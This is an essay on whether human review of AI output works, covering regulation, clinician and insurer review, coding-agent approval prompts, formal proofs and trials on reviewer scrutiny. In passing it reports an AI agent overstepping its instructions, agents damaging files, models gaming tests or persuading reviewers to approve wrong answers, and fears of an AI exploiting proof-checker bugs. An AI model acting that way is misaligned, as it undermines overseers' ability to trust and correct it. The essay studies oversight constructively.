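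Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly covers what human overseers must be able to do. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Another article requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include emergency triage and health insurance pricing. A hospital could meet these requirements with a well-trained doctor and a working stop button, even if the doctor never had time to read the output. The requirements for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026, but that year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

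Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling (automated processing to evaluate a person). Because this factor concerns the particular decision, a reviewer who had full authority but didn't use it should not count as meaningful human involvement. The Act allows more automated decisions than before if people can contest them and obtain human intervention, but it keeps tighter limits on decisions that use health data.

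California's SB 1120 contains the most concrete test of conduct. Only a licensed physician or another qualified professional, not an AI tool, may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and only after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. A Cigna doctor who signed 50 denials in ten seconds without seeing a record could hardly meet that standard where the law applies. But if a doctor opened each file, glanced at it and signed, an inspector would need more than the access log to prove that the doctor hadn't considered it.

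None of these laws requires an organization to show that its reviewers catch errors. A regulator could require hospitals and insurers to show this through tests with planted errors, or through audits that record the AI's recommendation separately from the final decision.

### Whether to keep the clinician

Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that regulators rely too heavily on individual clinicians. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* reports his view that most clinicians lack either the expertise or the time to evaluate medical AI. His example is a program that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where its developers trained it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of that hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. A doctor looking at one X-ray has little chance of discovering this problem,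 which shows up when someone compares results across hospitals.

In the short term, Price proposes giving clinicians narrow, clearly defined oversight tasks, with training and continued monitoring. In the long term, he wants regulators to test AI systems on the assumption that clinicians will provide little oversight, and experts to audit random samples once the systems are in use. He thinks this could also bring medical expertise to places with few doctors. Utah's pilot is similar, but reviewing 250 renewals is a much weaker test than the independent evaluation he proposes.

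In a 2026 *Lancet* viewpoint summarized by Pakenham-Walsh (2026), Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that human review works more as symbolic reassurance than as protection. They say clinicians have too little time to question AI outputs, and a single reviewer can't see harms that fall on particular groups of patients. They would give communities the authority to suspend harmful systems and shift liability from clinicians to the organizations that design and deploy the systems. Shifting liability would address deference to AI caused by fear of lawsuits, but it wouldn't help clinicians recognize errors.

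*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) shows how rejecting an AI tool's output can burden a doctor more than accepting it. In its example, a tool flags a thyroid lump as highly suspicious, but the doctor thinks it is a harmless cyst. Accepting the flag may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Rejecting it means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient and risking a lawsuit if the tool was right. The experiments with mock jurors suggest that the fear of a lawsuit is reasonable.

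These critics make a strong case against treating a clinician's signature as proof of safety, but removing the clinician wouldn't necessarily make patients safer. Even a reviewer who catches only a third of errors would stop about 17 of 50 faulty drafts that the tool would otherwise send to patients. This benefit could disappear if developers or hospitals tested the system less carefully because they expected a clinician to catch what they missed. Clinicians also know things about patients that the model was never given, and they can ask for more. The doctor who wondered whether a nauseated patient was pregnant didn't need to understand how the model worked. Price's alternative requires testing and auditing that many small hospitals can't afford, so dropping the clinician before someone else takes over that work would leave those hospitals without either safeguard.

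Another argument for keeping human review of insurance denials is that its cost discourages insurers from denying small claims, even if the reviewers aren't good at it. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims. PXDX removed most of that cost. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PXDX list, it expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. If each denial had required a few hundred dollars' worth of real review, Cigna would have lost money by adding the test.

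Costly review protects patients from mass denials of small claims, even if the reviewer has no better judgment than the software, because the insurer can't profitably deny them. For the same reason, it also keeps some useless treatments covered. But this protection lasts only as long as review takes real work, and a review that takes 1.2 seconds costs the insurer almost nothing.

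## Software and proofs too long for a reviewer to read

Cigna could have given its doctors the patients' files and an hour for each claim, but some AI output is so long that no employer could give a reviewer enough time to read it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes such a case. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, which has more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026, he used Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. The work took 11 days, with one engineer supervising about 64 copies of Claude at the peak.

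Suppose a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour. Reading a program as long as the original once would take about 1,340 hours, or 122 hours for each day of the project. The change Sumner merged added 1,009,272 lines, which would take 229 hours a day to read. Even at 4,000 lines an hour, he would have had to read for 23 hours a day.

Sumner concentrated on the process that produced the code. He read the guide that told Claude how to translate each Zig pattern, tried the method on three files before running it on all 1,448, and watched the output for problems. When something went wrong, he changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Two more copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the change and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case they found code that compiled and looked plausible but would have freed the same memory twice.

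The main check was Bun's existing test suite, which compares the program's behavior with the expected results more than a million times on each of three main platforms. The tests are written in a third language, so they could run on the new version unchanged. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, and merged the code once they all passed on six platforms.

A failed test would have stopped the merge, and many earlier builds did fail, so this wasn't rubber-stamping. The translation introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed, while the new version fixed 128 bugs in the old one. Nobody knows how many faults remain, so we can't calculate a hit rate. But users have had a chance to find them, because the Rust version was apparently running on millions of devices by July (Simon Willison, 2026). Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he has a reason to present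 the project favorably.

### Approving one command at a time

A coding agent can also ask for approval of steps small enough to read. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so these rates don't show how many dangerous ones users would have stopped.

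Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic also ran the same commands through a classifier, a model that decides which actions to block.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
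|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The classifier alone stopped 89.0% of the commands. Adding the testers' refusals would have raised that to only 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Ordinary users refuse 3% of all prompts. If the testers refused safe commands at that rate, their discrimination (the refusal rate for dangerous commands minus the rate for safe ones) fell from about 0.14 to 0.02, making the checkpoint almost nominal. Some of the fall may reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since people who click fastest get there soonest.

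The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also used the results to justify making the classifier the default. In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

People do much better when they know what to look for. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands across 40,000 plays* (Wauters, 2026) reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. They caught about two-thirds of the threats, roughly five times the testers' rate. The game used different commands from the ones the testers saw, and about a third of them were threats, but the gap suggests that many of the testers could have recognized the threats and weren't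 paying attention.

Some permission prompts don't give even an attentive reviewer enough information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run setup.py, which looks routine even though the file could contain any instructions. Of 290 reports of agents damaging files, 31 involved uninformative prompts like this and 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking. A few involved both.

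Many users get so many approval prompts that they switch them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with approvals disabled. In a small study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read them carefully. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. A tool that treats repeated approval as a sign of trust could therefore give an agent more freedom because its user was tired.

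It is less clear whether people also become careless when they review finished code. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked agents' code, and reports that approval rose and scrutiny declined. But *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compared developers who used agents to 228 who didn't, and found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups, so something other than the agents may be responsible.

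Companies that make coding agents have tried to have them ask for approval less often. One method is a sandbox, an environment where an agent can act freely because it can't affect anything outside. Anthropic says sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Since August 2026, Anthropic has also been making the classifier the default, but manual approval returns if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

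Another method is to ask users to approve a plan instead of each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of individual requests. A plan is short, and users know better than anyone what they wanted. They may reject many plans out of preference, though, and a good plan protects them only if the agent follows it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers assumed the agent would follow the plan.

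Users can still oversee an agent without approving each step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often.

### Whether checking means redoing the work

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* argues that human review of long AI analyses is incoherent in principle. A police officer can oversee a tool that produces a risk score by adding context the tool lacks. But a general-purpose AI system that summarizes a case file does the officer's own analytical work. She can find an error in the summary only if she already knows the right analysis, in which case she didn't need the summary, or works it out herself, which means doing the work again. The police force therefore can't have both the time savings and the safeguard.

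This argument is strong for omissions but weak for claims that cite a source. Suppose a summary of a 300-page file makes 20 claims and cites a page for each. The officer can check them all by reading 20 pages, and will catch any claim that the cited page doesn't support. But she won't discover that the summary left out an alibi on page 212. To rule out omissions, she has to read the whole file.

People can recognize a right answer that they would have struggled to find. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but only a moment to check that 83 × 97 works. Checking an answer can take much less work than producing it when the answer comes with evidence that a fixed procedure can test. A formal proof is the clearest example.

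### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had written with Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, says that the points where a function called zeta equals zero all lie on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The proof was 17 million lines long. At 400 lines an hour, reading it once would take 42,500 hours, or about 21 years of full-time work.

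Alpöge's proof is in Lean, a language for formal proofs. A formal proof spells out every step, down to the basic rules of logic, so a computer can check it. Producing one used to take a great deal of work. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

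Lean users certified Alpöge's proof the day after its release, in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They didn't have to follow the argument, but they had to examine the formal statement, the definitions it uses, any added assumptions and the programs that checked the proof.

The formal statement, only a few lines long, is that if zeta is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. Someone had to confirm that this is the Riemann hypothesis, because a computer can check a proof of the wrong statement just as easily.

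*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a Xena post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example of a theorem stated incorrectly in Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. An obvious way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would discover that mistake when nobody could prove the statement.

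A statement that is too weak is harder to notice. If it covered only values of n divisible by 4, a case mathematicians settled centuries ago, Lean would accept a correct proof, and only a human reader would notice that most of the theorem was missing. Something similar happened in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard notes that in around 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

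*Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (KIberblick, 2026) points out that Alpöge could not have adjusted the statement to suit his proof, because it was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it more than a year earlier. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem he proved matched Mathlib's exactly.

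The definitions matter because a proof about a wrongly defined zeta function would not apply to the real one. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's definition, but other theorems depend on definitions that experts have not vetted. For example, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Reading them would take only 14 hours at the assumed speed, but Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions.

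A Lean file can declare something true without proving it, so a dishonest author could hide the conclusion among the assumptions. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, listed every assumption in the proof and found only Lean's three standard axioms.

The checking program could be wrong too. Lean checks every proof with a small component called the kernel. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts a spate of bugs found in the kernel and other checkers in 2026, as AI became good at finding them. Some feared that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. The community therefore ran several independently written checkers, including Breitner's, which comes with a proof that it can't accept a false proof. His took just over three minutes, and another took 28. They worked on an exported copy of the proof so that malicious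 code hidden in the original couldn't interfere.

Sutherland used Claude Code to run his checks, so AI from the same company helped write and check the proof. But nobody had to trust his setup, because dozens of people compiled the code themselves and got the same exported proof.

People could therefore check this proof without redoing the work. According to KIberblick, nobody yet understood the proof two days after its release, but people had good grounds to accept it and could have rejected it if it had used one extra axiom. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, shows that two short files contain the whole claim and 175,185 others support it. People needed to read the claim and the definitions behind it, and could leave the supporting files to checkers that they can examine once and reuse for every proof.

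### Why most software and all clinical advice are harder to check

This method works only if someone can write down exactly what counts as correct. For Bun, a complete specification would have to cover every command, error message and color on every platform, and might be as long and error-prone as the program itself. Sumner had an easier task than most developers because the old program showed what the new one should do, and the tests already existed. For new software, someone has to write the tests, and if the same AI writes both the program and the tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both.

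A passing test shows that a program gave the expected result for one input, in one version, on one machine. One of Bun's 19 faults appeared in the version for users but not in the version for developers, because Rust removes certain internal checks from the user version and one of those checks contained a necessary step. Another fault lowered the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. A test with a thousand files would never reveal that.

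Developers choose tests for the problems they can think of, so passing a million tests doesn't show that a program rarely fails in real use. If the tests were a random sample of that use, a million passes would let us be 95% confident that the program fails in fewer than about three uses per million. Passing is also weaker evidence when a developer trains a model to pass particular tests, as Wen and colleagues' programming experiment showed. The policing paper cites Rein (2025), who found that AI-written code that passed its tests was often still unfit for use.

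Some software has formal proofs. Amazon's cloud division uses Lean to prove security properties of Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. According to Lean's website, the proofs are about a model of Cedar, and engineers use tests to compare the model with the code that customers run. The proofs cover only the properties someone thought to state, and confidence in the code still depends partly on testing.

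Clinical advice has no complete specification either. A program could prove that a dose follows from a patient's weight and a guideline, but not that the recorded weight is right, that the guideline suits this patient, or that she would accept the side effects. Her outcome doesn't reliably show whether the advice was good, since patients sometimes do badly after good advice or come to no harm after bad advice.

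The case of the woman with constant nausea shows what a partial specification can miss. Software could have confirmed that the AI's draft named her drug correctly and recommended no dangerous combination. The draft would have passed those checks even though it failed to ask whether she was pregnant. A clinic could add that question to its checks for the next patient with nausea, but it can't list in advance every question a doctor might need to ask.

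## Trials of ways to restore scrutiny

No program can fully check clinical advice, so clinics will keep relying on people to catch its faults. In a 2026 commentary, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen name four conditions for doing this well. Clinicians need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations and a practical ability to intervene, according to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*.

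Someone who lacks the last of these isn't a gatekeeper. Reviewers who lack knowledge can't evaluate the output, those who lack time don't pay attention, and those who lack authority go along with it. But a reviewer can meet all four conditions and still give in. In the 2003 survey, US doctors had the right to refuse requests they thought inappropriate, yet they granted at least part of 63% of them. Some of the best trials therefore deal with willingness to refuse, which isn't on the list.

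Knowledge of the system may also be of little help in judging a single output, which requires evidence about the case itself. A doctor may know that a drafting tool makes a serious error in 5% of its replies and still not know whether the reply on her screen contains one. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had taken 20 hours of training on language models, and bad advice still lowered their scores.

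### Evidence the reviewer can check

Family doctors often can't tell whether bacteria or a virus caused a patient's cough. The level of C-reactive protein (CRP) in the blood rises when the body responds to an infection, and a test on a drop of blood measures it within minutes. The result doesn't depend on the patient's account or the doctor's impression, so it gives the doctor an independent check, as a link to the vaccination record does for someone reviewing an AI draft.

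Most of the evidence favors these tests. A 2022 Cochrane review of 12 trials with 10,218 participants found that C-reactive protein (CRP) tests probably reduce antibiotic prescribing for respiratory infections, as summarized in *Effect of a comprehensive package based on combined C-reactive protein* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). For flare-ups of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition, *Point-of-care biomarkers or laboratory-based tests to reduce antibiotic prescribing for COPD exacerbations* reports 59% lower odds of an antibiotic prescription with testing. However, four of the five CRP studies behind that figure weren't randomized, so doctors may have tested mainly the patients they already hoped to send home without an antibiotic.

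Xu, Wang and colleagues ran their own trial in 40 village clinics in Hubei, China. For six months, 20 clinics had a rapid test for CRP and a second blood marker, while the other 20 provided usual care. Doctors prescribed antibiotics in 50.7% of consultations for respiratory infections in the clinics with the test and 67.5% in the others, a difference of 13 percentage points after adjustment. About 0.3% of patients in each group went into hospital with a respiratory infection or sepsis within 30 days. The similar rates are reassuring, but these admissions were so rare that the trial can't rule out an increase of nearly half.

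The doctors used the test in only 7.4% of consultations, even though they earned a small fee each time. Even if every patient they tested would otherwise have received an antibiotic and none did, the results would have cut prescribing by only 7.4 points, leaving at least 5.6 of the 13 points to explain. The clinics with the test also got training, sticky notes with the thresholds for prescribing, leaflets for patients, and a monthly review of whether their prescriptions matched the test results, none of which the control clinics got. Much of the effect probably came from these additions.

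A test result on its own may do little to reduce prescribing. In *Is C-reactive protein the answer to antibiotics over-prescribing in primary care?*, Nurek, Hay and colleagues (2026) gave 202 British and Norwegian family doctors four written cases and let them ask for more information, including a C-reactive protein (CRP) result, which a computer randomly set to high or low. A high result raised the odds of a prescription by 84% compared with not asking for the test. A low result made no detectable difference and did not reassure doctors who already thought the patient needed antibiotics. Norwegian doctors asked for CRP in 77% of cases and British doctors in 28%, yet they prescribed antibiotics about equally often (39% and 42%).

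This looks like a gatekeeper who accepts evidence for approval and ignores evidence for refusal, although the "low" results weren't very low, at 18 to 32 milligrams per liter. The rule in the Chinese trial could still have justified an antibiotic at those readings if the second marker was high. Two of the four cases were abdominal complaints, including one suspected appendicitis, for which a low reading may not be very informative.

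The village doctors had a written rule for which results called for an antibiotic, and someone checked whether they followed it. The European doctors got a number and decided for themselves how to use it. The two studies differ in too many other ways to prove that the rule mattered, but it seems sensible to decide in advance what finding would lead to a refusal.

### Explanations, critics and debates

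Many AI tools offer an explanation instead of independent evidence. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested which format of explanation works best. 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. Some worked alone. The others got advice from GPT-4 as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning toward one diagnosis. The researchers did not correct errors in GPT-4's advice.

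| Format of the advice | Model's first answer correct | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Discrimination | Gain in accuracy over working alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 0.51 to 0.65 | 5.0 |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% | −0.05 to 0.24 | 2.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 0.60 to 0.64 | 12.2 |

The results are given as ranges because the radiologists' behavior varied with whether the explanation was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

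Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the model's reasoning helps doctors spot its errors. Their figures support this when reasoning is compared with the ranked list, but hardly when it is compared with the single diagnosis, because radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often in those two formats. Some of the advantage arose because the model was right more often when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers looked only at cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer significant, although another analysis that adjusted for the model's errors still favored reasoning.

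The clearest result is that the list did harm. When the model's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw its list of possible diagnoses still followed that choice most of the time. This is surprising because doctors normally write such lists to avoid fixing on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. All these figures are rough, because the model was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format. The model alone also did better than any group of radiologists, so on these cases they would have gained most by always agreeing with it.

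An explanation usually defends the answer, but a second AI can argue against it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticize code that ChatGPT had written. For naturally occurring bugs, people preferred its critiques to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. Pairing it with a human reviewer mainly reduced these false reports, and the pairs caught about as many real bugs as the critic did alone.

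Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two models argued for different answers to a question about a story that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. Wen and colleagues' evaluators faced a similar reading task but heard only one side, and they approved more wrong answers as the model became more persuasive.

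Judges in the debates could also rely on software that marked which quotations really appeared in the story. A debate about a patient would need the same check against the medical record, and one of the debaters would have to be right. If two copies of a model both overlook a possible pregnancy, they can argue about diet and acid reflux without ever mentioning the pregnancy.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

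A reviewer who has already reached her own conclusion should more easily notice when the AI's differs. *Nudging Guideline-Concordant Antibiotic Prescribing* (Meeker, Knight and colleagues, 2014) cites a classic psychology experiment in which people who had publicly given the right answer to an easy question were better at resisting a group that then gave the wrong one.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three alternatives to showing AI advice straight away, using suggestions for making meals healthier. Some of their 199 participants had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. People accepted wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, though the benefit went mainly to those who enjoy hard thinking. People also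 gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a hospital that chose its software by asking doctors what they liked would probably choose a less effective design.

Committing to an answer also makes good advice easier to dismiss. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but had little effect if they saw them afterward. In Nurek and colleagues' experiment, doctors' first impression of whether a patient needed antibiotics strongly predicted their final decision. If the AI is usually right and the doctor often wrong, as in Microsoft's study of difficult cases, a doctor who sticks to her first answer will do harm.

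A clinic can avoid this problem by using the doctor's answer to decide which cases need another look. In the earlier example, the doctor is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 95% of the time, and they disagree on 23 of 100 cases. If the clinic sends every disagreement to a specialist who can settle it, it catches four of the AI's five errors, even though the doctor is much less accurate than the AI. The remaining error is among the 77 cases on which they agree.

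The scheme works only if the doctor makes her diagnosis before seeing the AI's. If she sees the AI's first and drifts toward it, some of their disagreements disappear, and the errors those disagreements would have revealed go unnoticed. The scheme also requires a full human diagnosis for every patient and a specialist's time for nearly a quarter of them.

Reviewers can also lose their independence more gradually. In a study of student tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant, several enjoyed learning from its answers. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* warns that this learning, though it makes the work more rewarding, may lead reviewers to judge the system by standards they picked up from it.

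### Posters, written reasons and peer comparison

Doctors who approve a treatment they suspect is useless don't need another test. In a 2014 trial, Meeker's team tried to give doctors a reason to refuse. Seven clinicians at community clinics in Los Angeles hung a large letter with their photograph and signature in their examination rooms for 12 weeks. In it, they explained that antibiotics don't work on viruses and promised to avoid prescribing them when the drugs would do more harm than good. Another seven clinicians had no letter.

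Before the trial, both groups prescribed antibiotics in about 43% of visits for infections that didn't call for them. The rate fell to 33.7% among clinicians with the letter and rose to 52.7% among the others, a reduction of 19.7 points relative to the comparison group. Half of that reduction came from the rise in the comparison group's rate. The final period covered only 235 visits, and *Nudge strategies to improve healthcare providers’ implementation of evidence-based guidelines* gives a plausible range of 6 to 33 points for the effect.

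Meeker and colleagues also checked for side effects that would have undone the benefit. Clinicians didn't relabel infections to justify antibiotics, and they didn't prescribe less to patients who needed them. So the letter seems to have made them more accurate gatekeepers, not just stricter ones, though the trial was small.

Commitment posters then failed to reduce antibiotic dispensing in a large trial. In *Prescriber Commitment Posters to Increase Prudent Antibiotic Prescribing in English General Practice*, Sallis, Bondaronek and colleagues (2020) randomized 196 practices or groups of practices. Over six months, those with posters dispensed about six more antibiotic items per 1,000 patients than those without, with a plausible range from 10 fewer to 21 more.

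The English researchers counted all antibiotics, which dilutes any effect on the unnecessary ones, but dilution can't explain the failure. Practices dispensed about 463 items per 1,000 patients at the start. Sallis and colleagues cite estimates that 46% of antibiotics are for respiratory infections and that up to half of those are unnecessary, which makes about 106 items. In Los Angeles, the letter cut unnecessary prescriptions by a little over a third. The same proportional cut in England would have meant nearly 40 fewer items, far outside the range.

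The English doctors may never have felt committed. In Los Angeles, a member of the research team visited each clinic to take the photographs and obtain consent. English practices sent in a photograph and a handwritten name, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the doctors had done this themselves. English appointments also usually last 10 minutes, half as long as American ones, which leaves less time to talk a patient out of a prescription. A French trial put a similar charter in waiting rooms, but few doctors felt publicly bound by it, according to *French general practitioners’ and patients’ acceptability of a public commitment charter*. A clinic that asks doctors to tick a box promising to review AI drafts carefully would probably get the English result.

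Some English practices also played a recorded message to patients who phoned for an appointment, saying that their doctors don't prescribe antibiotics for colds and flu. The posters and message together didn't clearly beat usual care in the main analysis. In a secondary analysis that separated the two, the message was associated with about 18 fewer antibiotic items per 1,000 patients. If that result holds up, patients' requests were easier to change than doctors' responses to them.

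Meeker's team tested three other approaches in a trial published in 2016, with 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. For 18 months, some clinicians saw suggestions for other treatments when they ordered an antibiotic, some had to type a justification into the patient's record, some got a monthly email comparing their rate of inappropriate prescribing with that of the best performers, and some got more than one of these. Inappropriate prescribing fell in every group, including the control group, but it fell about seven percentage points further with written justification and five further with peer comparison. The suggestions had no clear effect.

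The researchers then switched everything off and watched for another year. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* gives the results.

| Group | Inappropriate prescribing when the trial ended | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Written justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |

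Only the peer comparison group still did clearly better than the control group. Written justification had worked by making approval take more effort than refusal, so approval became easy again once the prompt disappeared. The researchers suggest that peer comparison lasted because careful prescribing had become part of how doctors saw themselves. Debra Goff, a pharmacist who wasn't involved in the study, told CIDRAP that nobody wants to be a low performer.

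Accountability has also helped people who supervise machines. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) report that participants in a simulated flight task made fewer mistakes through relying on the automation when they were told they would have to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

To compare doctors on how well they review AI drafts, a manager first needs to know whose approvals were wrong. Software can count unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions because the record shows when a diagnosis doesn't call for the drug. Most AI drafts have no comparable record showing whether approval was a mistake. Ranking doctors by approval rate would reward those who refuse more drafts, whether or not they refuse the right ones.

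### Planted errors in routine work

Airports test their baggage screeners with fake threats. Software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener learns afterward whether they missed it. The supervisor gets a hit rate for each screener, and the screener gets feedback that real bags almost never provide.

It also makes weapons less rare, which helps because people are more likely to miss things they seldom see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Reviewers of a good AI system face the same problem because its errors are rare.

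A clinic could do the same with drafted replies. Software would occasionally add a known error to a draft, and if the doctor pressed "send", it would hold the message back and show her what she had missed. This safeguard has to be more reliable than the doctor, or the test will cause harm by letting planted errors reach patients.

Suppose a doctor handles 50 drafts a day, one of them with a planted error, and catches 12 of the 40 errors planted over two months, or 30%. With only 40 errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45% (a 95% interval by Wilson's method, which suits small counts). If the clinic planted ten errors of each of four kinds and she caught three of one kind, the range for that kind would be 11% to 60%, too wide to show which kinds of error she catches well.

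The clinic also needs to know how often she substantively changes sound drafts. If an auditor has confirmed that 40 other drafts were sound and she substantively changed two of them, her false-alarm rate is 5% and her discrimination is 0.25. If she changed 12, her discrimination is zero, and the 30% is no evidence that she can tell flawed drafts from sound ones.

Whether 30% is good enough depends on how often the AI is wrong and how many faults the clinic can accept. If a share f of drafts is faulty and the clinic can accept faults in a share t of all drafts, the reviewer has to catch at least 1 − t/f of the faulty ones. If 5% of drafts are faulty and the clinic can accept 1%, she has to catch at least 80%. This doctor would miss about 35 of every 50 faults, and 27 even at the top of her range, so the clinic shouldn't rely on her review. To be reasonably confident that a reviewer's true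 rate is at least 80%, the clinic would want to see her catch 37 of 40 faults.

With a better AI system, the doctor needs a lower hit rate. If only 1.2% of drafts were faulty, a hit rate of 17% would meet the same tolerance, and this doctor would probably pass, though most of the safety would then come from the system.

A checkpoint can be worth keeping even if it isn't safe to rely on. If the doctor spends a minute on each of 1,000 drafts and stops 15 of the 50 faults, she spends about 67 minutes for each fault she stops. That is a short time to catch a missed blood clot but a long time to catch an outdated phone number. She should keep reading the drafts, but the clinic should stop telling patients that a doctor's review makes the drafts safe.

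Planted errors test only whether reviewers catch the kinds of faults someone thought to plant. Reviewers may also learn to recognize planted errors by their style, so it is better to reuse real errors the system has made. And nobody can calculate a hit rate until someone with authority settles what counts as a fault. The tutors who reviewed the AI learning assistant didn't agree on what it should do, and one noticed that they had treated the same behavior as a problem in one conversation and as a good thing in another.

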